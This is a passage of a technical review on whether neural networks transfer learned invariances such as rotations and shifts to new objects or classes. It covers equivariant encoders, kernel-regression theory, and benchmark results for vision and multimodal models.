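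Templates made from noise worked for faces, and vice versa. In both cases, recognition was as good for large shifts as for small ones. This is the clearest of these demonstrations that a transformation learned on some objects can be applied to a wholly unfamiliar object seen once, although it covers only shifts, the simplest kind of transformation, and objects on plain backgrounds.

### Operators on a learned encoding

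Shifts move pixels in the same way in every picture, but changing an object's colour affects some pixels more than others. More recent methods therefore train an encoder so that such changes in the image correspond to simple operations on the encoder's output.

*Quantised Transforming Auto-Encoders* (Jiao and Henriques, 2021) uses an encoder whose output is a grid of numbers with one axis for each kind of change, such as a change in an object's angle or colour. Moving the numbers along an axis represents that change. On an axis for angles, numbers that leave one end return at the other, much as they do in the fixed operator that Dinh and Deny used for digits. Training uses pairs of pictures that differ by known amounts. The network encodes one picture, moves the encoding back by those amounts and decodes it to match the other picture. The encoder and decoder are learned, but the designer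 supplies the operator and the amounts.

Jiao and Henriques ran one test on 480,000 computer-generated pictures of simple objects in a room. The object's shape, size, colour and orientation varied, as did the colours of the wall and floor. They left out one combination, such as blue spheres, and tested whether the network could produce it from other pictures. They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises by 10 decibels for every tenfold drop in the average squared pixel error.

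The score was 28.5 decibels for blue spheres, 27.8 for cubes in front of a red wall and 24.3 for large cylinders. It was 28.0 in the ordinary test on this dataset, so only the large cylinders were clearly harder than familiar combinations. An older design, which adds the amount of each change to entries of the encoding instead of moving them along an axis, scored between 17.6 and 18.5 on the same three combinations. That gap is weak evidence about new combinations in particular, because the older design scored only 7.8 in the ordinary test.

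A blue sphere is also not an entirely new object, since the network had seen spheres in other colours and other objects in blue. Jiao and Henriques came closer to testing a new object with SmallNORB, a set of photographs of 50 toys in five categories. They trained on five toys from each category and tested on the other five. For each test toy, the network received one photograph and had to produce images of the toy from other angles and in other lighting. It scored 25.0 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 6% of the brightness range, compared with 22.8 for the best alternative. On photographs of 300 household objects, the advantage disappeared (19.74 against 19.73). Both tests used new objects from categories the network had seen in training.

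The grid is limited as a model of a group because moves along different axes give the same result in either order, whereas a rotation and a shift generally do not. The method still handled combinations of rotations and shifts on handwritten digits. Jiao and Henriques suggest that the network compensates by storing information in the part of the encoding that the operator does not change.

*Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models* (Park, Biza and colleagues, 2022) combines a learned encoder with a known group in a world model, a network that predicts the next state of a scene after an action. The designer specifies the group and how it acts on the internal representation and on the actions. The encoder, an ordinary network, learns to produce the representation from pictures, and an equivariant network learns to predict the effects of the actions.

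In one environment, five shapes move on a grid, and the possible actions are up, down, left and right. A quarter turn anticlockwise, g, changes "up" into "left". If T(z, a) is the predicted state after action a in state z, equivariance gives

T(z, left) = gT(g⁻¹z, up).

To predict a move to the left, the model can turn the scene clockwise, move the shape up, and turn the scene back. The four actions form a single orbit under quarter turns, so "up" can represent them all.

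Park and colleagues trained the model only on "up" and tested it on all four actions. After ten steps, its predicted state was closer to the correct state than to any other state in the test data in 100% of cases, compared with 2.8% for a model without the symmetry. The learned part contributed little to this difference, because even an ordinary convolutional network was equivariant in this simple environment. The model generalised to the other actions because of the rule that the designer had supplied.

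A second environment shows blocks at an angle, so rotating the image is not the same as rotating the scene. Park and colleagues excluded only "left" from the training data. Their model succeeded in 99.9% of cases, compared with 52.3% for a model without symmetry and 83.7% for one that assumed that the pixels rotate. It is less clear whether the encoder had learned how the scene rotates. Rotating two scenes changed the distance between their final representations much less than in the model without symmetry (0.005 against 0.181), but the learned network's equivariance error, measured directly, was almost the same in both models (0.96 against 0.98).

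Park and colleagues also bound the error on actions missing from the training data. The bound has three parts: the error ε₁ on the training actions, the error ε₂ in the equivariance of the predictions, and the error ε₃ in the equivariance of the encoded outcome. For a transformed scene and action, the prediction is within ε₂ of the transformed original prediction. That is within ε₁ of the transformed encoding of the original outcome, provided that the group preserves distances. This in turn is within ε₃ of the encoding of the true new outcome, so the total error is at most

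ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃.

The bound covers new actions, provided every action is a transformed version of one in the training data. The test scenes contained the same kinds of objects as the training scenes, so these experiments do not show whether the model would work for an object it had seen only once.

Mousavi, Lingsch and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Universal Latent Spaces for Operator Learning*, separate the transformation from the object before encoding. Their network encodes physical fields, such as the pressure at each point in a region, but they trained it only on functions generated from formulas. It divides a field into patches, brings each patch to a standard position, size and amplitude (a form of canonicalisation), and stores the original values in a separate record. This design guarantees that shifting or enlarging a patch changes only the record, whatever the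 patch contains. Mousavi and colleagues also report from experiments that moving the learned representation in a direction that edits one field can make a corresponding edit in unrelated fields.

### The operator must not depend on the object

All these methods need the transformation to act on the representation in the same way whatever the object. For an encoder E and an operator M(g), the condition is

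E(gx) = M(g)E(x),

with the same M(g) for the training objects and for the new one. If every object had its own operator, a learner would need several views of the new object to find it, and the advantage of having seen other objects would be lost.

Stored templates meet the condition because a shift moves the pixels of a face exactly as it moves those of a noise pattern. The condition fails for rotation in depth, where the change in the picture depends on the object's three-dimensional shape. Miller and colleagues must also assume that the new character varies about as much as the old ones did, because they take probabilities as well as transformations from the old characters.

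For a learned operator, the training objects also have to be varied enough. Suppose a network sees cups from above and encodes each one as two arrows. When a cup turns by 30°, the first arrow should turn by 30° and the second by 60°. A cup with two identical handles on opposite sides looks the same after a half turn, so its encoding must be the same too. A half turn reverses the first arrow and brings the second back to where it started, so the first arrow must be zero. If all the training cups have two such handles, the data contain no information about how the first arrow should turn. The learned operator can work perfectly on all of them and still fail on a mug with one handle, because only the first arrow can distinguish the mug's front from its back.

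Training on varied objects is enough for a linear encoder like the one Dinh and Deny used to generalise to a new object. A deeper encoder has no such guarantee, because training may not have constrained how it encodes the new object.

The condition only needs to hold approximately. Suppose M represents one step of a transformation and preserves distances, and that applying M once to the encoding of any view of the new object gives a result within δ of the correct encoding. After k steps, the errors add up to at most kδ. If the learner knows that a new view is k steps from the labelled example, it can apply M⁻¹ k times to the new view's encoding, and the result will be within kδ of the labelled example's encoding. Nearest-neighbour matching then gives the right label as long as the encodings of all other classes' examples are more than 2kδ from that of the labelled example. With δ = 0.02 and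 five steps, they have to be more than 0.2 away.

The learner cannot measure δ from a single view of the new object. It can only estimate δ from other objects held out of training, and the estimate is reliable only if those objects differ from the training objects as much as the new one does. For example, we cannot use the error on unfamiliar toys from familiar categories to tell how large the error will be for a new category.

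## Do ordinary networks carry an invariance over to new classes?

The methods in the last two sections give a network an explicit way to handle a transformation, such as a matrix, a set of stored views or a distribution of angles. Most image classifiers lack this and learn only from labelled pictures. If such a classifier sees some classes in every pose, will it recognise other classes in poses missing from their training pictures? Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, compare this to a child who can turn a toy to see it from every side but sees heavy furniture from only a few.

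### One digit without its upright pose

Perin and Deny rotated every MNIST digit to N equally spaced angles. In one run, they trained networks on 5s at every angle except upright and on the other nine digits at every angle, then tested them on upright 5s. They also held back a tenth of the remaining pictures as an ordinary test. They repeated this with each digit in place of the 5s, using three kinds of network: a multilayer perceptron (in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer), a convolutional network and a small vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches.

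With eight angles, all three networks were about as accurate on the ordinary test as on the training data, but considerably less accurate on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help. The missing-pose test is fairly lenient, since the networks had seen 5s at seven of the eight angles and every other digit at all eight.

Accuracy on the missing pose rose with the number of angles, and with enough angles the networks generalised. With eight angles, the closest 5s in the training data are tilted by 45° to either side. With 36, they would be tilted by only 10° and would look much more like an upright 5. A network that had learned how rotation works from the other digits would not need 5s so close to the missing pose.

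### Why the complete classes do not help

Perin and Deny explain the result with kernel regression, which describes very wide networks under certain kinds of training. The kernel measures how similar two inputs are. It depends on the architecture and stays fixed during training. The regression predicts labels from these similarities, weighting them so that every training example gets its correct label.

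Their simplest case has two parallel circles of radius 1, a distance Δ apart. Each circle has N evenly spaced points, and the points on one circle face the gaps on the other. Points on the first circle are labelled +1 and points on the second are labelled −1. Each set of N points is an orbit of the same rotation group. One point on the first circle is missing from the training data, and the regression has to predict its label.

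1. List all 2N points in order of angle, so that the two circles alternate. The labels then read +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on.
2. Write the similarity of every pair of points in a table K, called the Gram matrix. Similarity depends only on distance, and therefore only on how many places apart two points are in the list. Each row of K is the row above it moved along by one place, which makes K a circulant matrix.
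3. Multiply K by a wave that completes k cycles around the list. For a circulant matrix, the result is the same wave multiplied by a number λ_k. The alternating labels are the fastest possible wave, with N cycles, so K multiplies them by λ_N.
4. Find the error e, where the regression predicts 1 − e at the missing point. If we added the missing point to the data with this predicted value, the fit would stay the same, so the point would get a weight of zero. The weights are K⁻¹ times the list of values. With the true label, the missing point would have a weight of 1/λ_N. Lowering its value by e lowers its weight by e times the diagonal entry of K⁻¹, which is the average of 1/λ_k over all 2N waves. The weight is therefore zero when

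e = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ_k).

The prediction has the correct sign if e is less than 1. For the similarity exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two points, the formula gives these predictions for the missing point, whose true label is +1:

| Distance between circles | 4 points per circle | 8 points per circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.79 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.85 |

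Moving the circles apart raises λ_N, because each point then resembles the points on its own circle more than those on the other. Adding points makes neighbours on the same circle almost identical, which pushes some of the other λ_k towards zero and so raises the average of 1/λ_k. The error therefore depends on how far apart the classes are and how densely the data cover each orbit.

Neither of these involves learning the symmetry. The regression does not learn that rotation preserves labels from having all the points of the second circle. Those points only act as nearby examples with the wrong label, and the prediction improves as the second circle moves away.

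### From circles to digits

The kernel of a multilayer perceptron depends on the dot product of two pictures, which stays the same when both rotate together. The similarity of two views of one digit therefore depends only on the angle between them, as on the circle. Views of two different digits do not alternate as regularly. Perin and Deny averaged the Gram matrix along its diagonals to make it circulant, and they acknowledge that they had no prior justification for this step. In tests on random pairs of digits at eight angles, however, the formula closely tracked the exact error of kernel regression and roughly matched the error of trained networks of ordinary width.

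Of the two quantities in the formula, λ_N grew with the distance between the average pictures of the two orbits, and the average of 1/λ_k grew as the orbits became smaller. Rotating a nearly round 0 hardly changes it, so its orbit is very small and its missing pose is easy to predict.

Perin and Deny then extended the calculation to all ten digits, with 13 handwritten examples of each. The predicted accuracy rose gradually as the number of angles increased, much as a trained network's did. There was no sudden jump that would suggest the network had learned the symmetry.

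The theory also covers convolutional networks, and it gives an error of exactly zero when the architecture guarantees the right invariance. A network that averages its feature maps over all positions is invariant to shifts, so missing shifts cause no error. If the last layer instead has a separate weight for each position, the network generalises poorly to missing shifts, even though its convolution layers are equivariant to them.

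The results for rotation were less clear-cut. The convolutional network that averages over positions has no built-in invariance to rotation, yet its error on missing rotations was very low, though not zero. Perin and Deny suggest that this is because small patches of a digit look alike at different angles. When they used filters that did not overlap, the network failed on some pairs of digits. An architecture can therefore help with a symmetry it was not designed for, but this is not guaranteed.

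### Kernels that change during training

This theory assumes that the kernel stays fixed. Real networks also learn features, which changes the similarities between inputs, and Perin and Deny do not rule out that a network could learn a symmetry this way. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) studies a kernel method that learns features. After each fit, the method finds the input directions that the fitted function responds to most and adjusts the kernel to emphasise them.

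The task was to add two numbers on a clock face with p hours, where p is prime. Swapping the two numbers leaves the sum unchanged, and so does adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second. These changes generate a group that can turn any pair into any other pair with the same sum. With p = 61 there are 3,721 pairs. After training on a random half of them, the method reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs.

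When Tomàs and colleagues held out only the 61 doubles, such as (4, 4), from training, accuracy on them was 0%. Removing one more random pair from the training data raised test accuracy to 98% with one type of kernel. With another type, it took about 200 removals to reach 91%. When they removed each pair together with its mirror image, such as (3, 5) with (5, 3), accuracy stayed near zero however many they removed.

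The learned features suggest why. After training without the doubles, they represented only the identity and the swap. The swap turns (3, 5) into (5, 3) but leaves (4, 4) unchanged, so it cannot take any training pair to (4, 4). The other symmetry would take (3, 5) to (4, 4), but the method had not learned it. Removing a random pair leaves its mirror image in the training data, so the swap no longer maps that data onto itself.

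In another test, Tomàs and colleagues began with features that represented only the swap and trained on a random half of the pairs for p = 29. The method was right on exactly those unseen pairs whose mirror images were in the training data, so it generalised only within the orbits of the swap.

Feature learning can therefore extract a symmetry from data, but it may find a smaller group than the task has, even with almost all the data. The evidence is experimental rather than a proof, and it comes from an unusually favourable task. Each number is a list with a single 1, so the symmetries only rearrange entries, and they can turn any input into any other with the same label. MNIST lacks this last property, as Tomàs and colleagues point out, because no simple group turns one person's 5 into everyone else's.

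### Classes with few examples

Real data sets often have many pictures of a few classes and only a few pictures of most others. The rare classes show little of the variation in lighting, angle or background seen in the common ones. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested whether networks compensate by transferring invariance from the common classes to the rare ones.

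They used Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, and removed pictures until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5. They then transformed each remaining picture once, by a random amount. In one version of the data they rotated the characters, in another they changed the brightness of the background, and in a third they made the strokes thicker or thinner.

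To measure invariance, they compared the probabilities that a classifier assigns to the classes before and after a transformation. If p_j is the probability of class j before and q_j the probability after, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the sum of p_j ln(p_j/q_j) over all classes. Their measure is the average of this over many pictures and transformations. It is zero for a perfectly invariant classifier. If a rotation changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is

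0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23.

For all three transformations, the divergence was higher in smaller classes. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 random choices of which characters were common, so the pattern did not come from some characters being harder than others. Showing the rare classes more often late in training reduced the divergence but did not eliminate the pattern, since repeating five pictures adds no new angles.

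Small classes had fewer characters as well as fewer transformations, and either could have caused the problem. Zhou and colleagues therefore made another data set in which every class had the same number of original characters, and larger classes only had more transformed copies of them. The pattern remained. Like Perin and Deny's networks, these classifiers were invariant mainly for classes whose training examples included the variation.

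### Moving the variation explicitly

To remedy this, Zhou and colleagues trained a second network to transform pictures. It learned from the whole data set, without class labels, to produce varied versions of any picture. The classifier then trained on generated versions of pictures from the rare classes. This made its invariance more even across classes of different sizes, with the largest gains in the smallest classes.

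It also improved accuracy, averaged equally over classes, on several photographic data sets. Combined with the best training method for unbalanced data that Zhou and colleagues tried, it raised accuracy on German traffic signs from 77.3% to 81.4%, and on a 100-class set of small photographs from 43.2% to 44.4%. It did not improve accuracy on iNaturalist, which has 8,142 species. Zhou and colleagues suggest that varying such pictures without changing the species may require a stronger generator.

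These gains do not all come from transferring the intended invariance. On the characters with varying backgrounds, generated pictures gave 58.9% accuracy, compared with 54.5% for augmentation with the true brightness changes, probably because the generator had also learned natural variation in handwriting. Zhou and colleagues did not apply the remedy to rotation, because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned rotation. Generated pictures lowered accuracy on some of the larger classes, so Zhou and colleagues used them only for classes below a certain size.

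The method of Singhal et al. and the latent operators of Dinh and Deny also keep the transformation separate from the classifier. This separation does not guarantee transfer to new classes, since the method of Singhal et al. worked on only some of the unfamiliar digits.

### Have larger models changed the picture?

Larger models have become much better at recognising familiar objects in unusual poses. Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 37 networks in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* and found that very large networks trained on very large data sets were already quite robust, but even the best network failed on 14.5% of random poses.

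In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered three-dimensional models of 51 everyday objects, upright and rotated, on an empty background. People and networks then chose between two names for the object in each image, so guessing would be right half the time.

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
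| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The first row of networks contains models that only classify pictures, and the remaining models connect pictures with text. One of the classifiers was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images but scored only 70.1% on rotated objects. The five vision networks scored between 91% and 100% on the same objects tilted by only 10°, so the artificial look of the pictures does not explain the errors.

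The choice of pictures made the test harder for networks. Ollikka and colleagues used another network, EfficientNet, to select the poses, and nearly half of the rotated pictures were ones it had got wrong. The gap between people and networks was smaller on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had got right, but the five vision networks still averaged 80.0% on these, while people were almost perfect.

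Gemini's results show that a model can match people on this test, but not how. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that it may compare the picture with each of the two names, as a person might, or that it may have trained on more pictures of rotated objects. The test objects were available online, so its training data may have included them. If Gemini had seen most kinds of object from most sides, it would not need to transfer anything between classes. Perin and Deny's theory also predicts that accuracy improves as the data cover each orbit more densely.

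A better test of transfer uses shapes that are rare in training data. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if one picture was a rotation of another. When it was, GPT-5.2 was correct for 99.0% of photographs, 84.8% of sketches and 70.2% of handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct for 85.3%, 73.2% and 55.1%. When the second picture showed something else, both models were almost always correct, except that GPT-5.2 was wrong for 19% of the characters.

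Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models depend on familiarity rather than geometry. Their results for printed letters do not fully support this, because GPT-5.2 recognised only 53.4% of rotated letters in Times New Roman, one of the most familiar typefaces. They also rotated photographs and sketches by quarter and half turns, but characters by 10° to 90°. The models did better when asked whether two pictures showed the same object, so some of the errors may come from the question about rotation rather than from a failure to recognise the shape.

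Recognising an object from a new side is also different from knowing how far it has turned. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, gave models pairs of photographs of the same product on a turntable. In 97.9% of cases, GPT-5.4 could tell whether the product had turned. It correctly classified the turn as small, medium or large in 53.1% of cases, compared with 88.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing. Three smaller models, asked to pick the exact angle, chose 0°, 90° or 180° at least 91.8% of the time, and did much the same without the pictures.

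The smaller models' internal representations contained more information about the angle than their answers did. Wang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on these representations, and it predicted the rough size of the turn more accurately than the models did. They then trained a small decoder to extract this information and gave its output to each model as text, which raised average accuracy across their eight tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 percentage points. Part of the weakness is therefore in how the models use the information they encode, which further training might fix.

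Scaling has therefore improved recognition a great deal, but these tests do not show that larger-scale models have learned to transfer an invariance to new classes. Models newer than GPT-5.4 are available and may score higher. The cause of a higher score would still be unclear unless the experimenters also controlled which poses of each class were in the training data, as Perin and Deny did with their digits.

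## When do the transformations fail to connect the examples?

A labelled example determines the answer only for inputs that the network's transformations can produce from it. Even if a network has learned every rotation perfectly, this does not help when the new input is not a rotated version of the labelled one. Some of these failures need more labels, while others need better training or a different representation.

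### One class, many orbits

Two inputs lie on different orbits if the transformations preserve a quantity that differs between them. For example, shifting, rotating or uniformly enlarging a chair preserves the ratio of its back height to its seat height, so no sequence of these transformations can turn a chair with a ratio of 1 into one with a ratio of 1.5.

*Geometric Deep Learning and Equivariant Neural Networks* (Gerken, Aronsson and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the group acts transitively on the input positions, the designer of an equivariant layer can choose a filter at one base position, and equivariance gives the filter at all the others. Otherwise, the layer needs a base position and a filter for every orbit. Similarly, a network needs one labelled example for every orbit of examples.

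A class like "chair" contains a continuous range of orbits. Shifts and rotations in space have six dimensions. If chairs differ in ten independent measurements, such as the width of the seat and the angle of the back, the space of chairs in all poses has sixteen dimensions. Each orbit covers six of them, and the other ten belong to the quotient space. The number of examples needed depends on how the label varies over those ten dimensions. A few chairs may be enough to learn the label "chair", but recognising each of 500 individual chairs takes at least 500 labelled pictures.

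Adding transformations merges some of these orbits. For example, lengthening the legs can turn a dining chair into a bar stool. But a group must contain every composition of its members, so if it includes a 10% stretch, it also includes ten of them in a row, which make the legs 2.6 times as long. A group large enough to connect all chairs will probably also connect some chairs to tables, and then a single orbit contains objects with different labels.

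### Only part of an orbit is reachable

Shifting the row of pixels (3, 1, 0, 2) one place to the right gives (0, 3, 1, 0), because the 2 falls off the edge. Shifting back gives (3, 1, 0, 0). The 2 could have been any number, so no rule can undo the first shift. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, avoid the problem as Dinh and Deny did, by letting pixels that leave one side return at the other. Camera images don't wrap around like this, so a digit 20 pixels wide is fully visible in only nine horizontal positions in a picture 28 pixels wide.

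The network cannot treat all the lossy shifts as symmetries and still tell digits apart. A shift that pushes the digit out of the frame turns every digit into the same blank picture. If the label had to stay the same under that shift, every digit would have the same label as the blank picture. The designer therefore has to limit the shifts, and one labelled example then covers only the positions within the limit.

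Irreversible transformations can still connect examples, but only in one direction, so it matters which example is labelled. The proof that one value fixes an equivariant function uses a transformation from the labelled input to the new one, but not a transformation back. For example, a labelled sharp photograph determines the label of all its blurred versions, provided the object is still recognisable. A blurred photograph may match sharp photographs of several different objects, so labelling it is less informative.

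Joint limits restrict the transformations but don't always disconnect the examples. If a robot's wrist can turn from −120° to 120°, a turn of 100° is possible from 0° but not from 60°. Some allowed turn still connects any two positions within the range, so one demonstration can cover them all. The robot needs more demonstrations when the limits split the range into separate pieces. For example, an elbow that cannot straighten cannot move from a left bend to a right bend, so the robot needs a demonstration for each side unless the designer adds reflection to the group.

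A network may also have learned too few transformations. Suppose the inputs show an object in 36 poses, 10° apart, and the network has learned only a 40° turn. Repeating this turn gives nine poses before it returns to the start, so the 36 poses form four orbits, and the network needs an example from each. If it had learned a 70° turn, repeating it would give all 36 poses, and one example would be enough. The feature-learning method of Tomàs and colleagues failed in a similar way when it learned only the swap of two numbers, although the task had more symmetries.

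### One picture does not determine the next

A photograph of a mug with its handle hidden does not determine how the mug will look after a quarter turn. A group action must assign exactly one result gx to each input x, so this turn acts on objects but not on photographs. Rotations in depth are therefore not well defined on single photographs, which is a more basic problem than the lack of invertibility that Bouchacourt and colleagues describe.

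A milder version occurs when an object rotates in the plane of the picture in front of a detailed background, uncovering pixels it had hidden. Facebook AI's *Building AI that can understand variation in the world around us* (2021) points out that there are many ways to fill them in.

Depth causes trouble even for surfaces that stay visible. Suppose a distant camera views an object that turns by an angle θ about a vertical axis. A point starts at a horizontal distance x from the axis in the picture and at a depth z towards the camera. Its new horizontal position is

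x cos θ + z sin θ.

The picture shows a point's position x but not its depth z. If the object turns by 30°, a point at x = 0 moves 1 cm when its depth is 2 cm, and 5 cm when its depth is 10 cm. The change in the picture therefore depends on the object's shape.

Objects with similar shapes should then change in similar ways, and Leibo and colleagues tested whether this similarity is enough for a rotation learned from some objects to carry over to others. They used the same stored-template method that had transferred shifts between faces and noise. The objects were computer-generated faces, cones with small bumps, and pyramids standing between two walls, each rendered every 5° from −95° to 95°. The system stored views of ten objects of one kind. It was then given one frontal view of a new object and had to distinguish other views of that object from views of different ones.

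The templates improved on a direct comparison of pixels only when they came from the same kind of object as the test objects. Face templates helped with new faces, but not with cones or pyramids. Leibo and colleagues therefore distinguish generic transformations from class-specific ones. A system can learn a generic transformation, such as a shift, from any objects, but it has to learn a class-specific one, such as rotation in depth, from objects of the same kind.

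They also measured how similarly two objects change as they turn. They took a video of each object rotating and computed the difference between successive frames. They multiplied the two objects' difference images pixel by pixel, added up the products, and averaged the sums over the video. Faces scored highest of the natural categories they tested. Chairs scored very low, and bent-wire shapes scored lowest. In a simulation that grouped 156 objects by this measure, 44% of the chairs and 64% of the animals ended up in groups of their own, but none of the faces did.

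By this measure, having seen other objects of the same class turn is a good substitute for extra views of a new object if the objects are faces, but a poor one if they are chairs. Rotation in depth also causes the most difficulty when the task is to recognise one particular object. Templates from any of the groups worked about equally well for distinguishing cars from airplanes, but face templates worked significantly better than the others for recognising individual faces.

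These experiments compared raw pixels, and a learned encoder can do better. In *Equivariant Neural Rendering*, Dupont, Bautista and colleagues (2020) rotate a three-dimensional representation of the scene instead of the picture. Their encoder turns one photograph into a 32 × 32 × 32 grid with 64 numbers in each cell. They rotate the scene by rotating this grid, interpolating where the rotated cells do not line up with the original ones. A second network then draws the rotated grid as a picture.

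Training uses two photographs of the same scene and the rotation between the two camera positions. The network encodes each photograph as a grid, rotates each grid to the other photograph's viewpoint, and learns to draw the other photograph from it. Training does not require the object's shape. The chair data set contained 6,591 objects with 50 views each.

Given one picture of a chair that was not in its training data, the network generated views from other sides with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.83 decibels. This is a typical pixel error of about 7% of the brightness range, though the blank background lowers the average. The best competing method reached 22.89 decibels, but it required the camera's position and took two minutes per chair, compared with 22 milliseconds for the network. A learned rotation can therefore transfer between chairs, even though chairs scored poorly as pixel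 templates.

The network can only guess an object's hidden side from other objects of the same category. On photographs of mountains in the Alps, the predicted views were sharp near the original viewpoint and blurred far from it. Dupont and colleagues attribute the blur to uncertainty, because many different backs could match the same front and the network produces only one answer. With mugs, the network sometimes left out the handle or drew it detached from the cup. The encoder also failed on viewpoints missing from its training, such as a tilted or zoomed camera. In all the tests, the new objects belonged to categories the network had trained on.

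With a representation like this, one photograph can stand for every view of the object if the label depends only on what the photograph shows or on what is typical of the category. If two cars differ only at the back, the learner cannot tell them apart using a photograph of the front, and needs a second photograph.

### Small errors add up

Many methods learn one step of a transformation and repeat it. Let φ be the correct operator for one step and φ̂ the learned one, and suppose that both preserve the length of every list of numbers they act on. Let ε be the largest error that φ̂ makes on any list of length 1, written ‖φ̂ − φ‖ = ε. Then after k steps

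‖φ̂ᵏ − φᵏ‖ ≤ kε.

For two steps, the proof is to add and subtract φ̂φ:

φ̂² − φ² = φ̂(φ̂ − φ) + (φ̂ − φ)φ.

Applying φ̂ or φ before or after the difference does not change any lengths, so each term on the right has size at most ε, and the sum is at most 2ε. For k steps, replacing the correct operators with learned ones, one at a time, gives

φ̂ᵏ − φᵏ = φ̂ᵏ⁻¹(φ̂ − φ) + φ̂ᵏ⁻²(φ̂ − φ)φ + … + (φ̂ − φ)φᵏ⁻¹.

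There are k terms, each of size at most ε, which proves the bound.

Errors can come close to this bound. Suppose a network learns a 36° turn as 35°. The error is 1° after one step and 10° after ten, when the object should be back where it started. In the units of the bound, the one-step error ε is about 0.01745, so the bound after ten steps is about 0.1745. The actual error is about 0.1743.

The learned turn of 35° also has different orbits from the correct turn of 36°. Ten turns of 36° make a full circle, but turns of 35° return to the start only after 72 steps and pass through every multiple of 5° on the way. Only two of the ten correct poses, 0° and 180°, are multiples of 5°, so the learned turn never exactly reaches the other eight from the labelled example.

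Errors can grow faster if the learned operator does not preserve lengths. An operator that turns a list by exactly 36° but also lengthens it by 5% at each step makes the list 63% too long after ten steps, since 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63. Dinh and Deny started from an operator that preserves lengths, but training can change all its entries, so the learned operator may not preserve lengths.

A classifier can tolerate some error, so one example can cover the poses within a limited number of steps. Suppose matching works as long as the total error is at most 3°, and each 1° step adds at most 0.05°. One example then covers 60 steps in each direction, or 121 poses including its own, so three evenly spaced examples cover all 360 poses. Halving the error per step would reduce this to two examples, and reducing it to 1/60° would make one example enough, because no pose is more than 180 steps away.

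The penalty that Dinh and Deny used, which makes 70 steps return to the start, can eliminate this kind of error. A rotation satisfies it exactly only if its angle is a multiple of 360°/70, or about 5.14°. The correct angle, 36°, is the seventh multiple, between 30.86° and 41.14°. If the data rule out those two neighbours and training brings the penalty to zero, only 36° is left.

In the experiments, composition errors probably caused part of the learned operator's loss of accuracy on distant horizontal shifts. At 14 pixels, with the true shift given, the fixed operator, which composes exactly, still reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for the learned one. The comparison is not conclusive, because each version trained its own encoder.

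### The representation has the wrong shape

Many methods are designed to store an object's pose and its identity in separate parts of the encoding, which is known as disentanglement. When an object turns, the pose part should change in the same way for every object, and the identity part should stay fixed. Bouchacourt and colleagues prove that no continuous encoder can do this perfectly for a finite group acting on all possible pictures.

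A picture of three pixels can be shifted cyclically. A typical picture, such as (1, 0, 0), has three different shifted versions, so the pose part of the representation needs three values. The black picture (0, 0, 0) is the same after every shift, so its pose part would have to take all three values at once, which no function can do.

The general proof works without symmetric pictures. Suppose the group has ten rotations, so the pose part has ten separate values. If a picture x fades gradually into its rotated version gx, the pixels change continuously, so a continuous encoder must change the pose part continuously too. The pose part cannot move between separate values without jumping, so it stays the same throughout the fade. It is therefore equal for x and gx, although the object has turned.

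Most of the half-faded pictures in this proof would never come from a camera, so the theorem doesn't establish how well an encoder could do on real data. In practice, the problem arises with nearly symmetric objects. An equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 120°. With a tiny dot added to one corner, the triangle and its turned version become different pictures, and the pose parts of their encodings must be far apart. But the two pictures are still almost identical, so a continuous encoder has to give them almost the same encoding.

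Bouchacourt and colleagues saw failures of this kind in training. They trained a network whose operator rotated only the first two numbers of the encoding, and they gave it the correct angle for every training pair. On 2,000 random shapes made of straight lines, it often drew a different, stereotyped shape instead of rotating the input. Methods that had to find the rotation without labels mostly succeeded when the only digit was 4 but failed on all ten digits together. These tests don't rule out that a larger network with more training would do better.

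Their remedy is what they call a distributed operator, which acts on the whole encoding. Dinh and Deny later used it as their fixed operator. For ten rotations, it moves the numbers round within blocks of ten. If a picture looks the same after a half turn, its blocks repeat after five places, so moving the numbers five places leaves the encoding unchanged too. If the symmetry is slightly broken, the blocks repeat only approximately, so the encoding can approach the symmetric case smoothly.

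A linear encoder for the distributed operator exists whenever the group consists of the repetitions of one transformation that rearranges the pixels, and no repetition leaves any pixel in place until all of them return to their starting positions. The proof compares traces, the sums of the matrices' diagonal entries. For finite groups, two sets of matrices are the same up to a change of coordinates if their traces agree for every transformation. The trace of a rearrangement is the number of pixels that stay in place. A cyclic shift moves every pixel and the distributed operator moves every number, so both have trace 0. Rotation fits only approximately, because the centre of the picture does not move.

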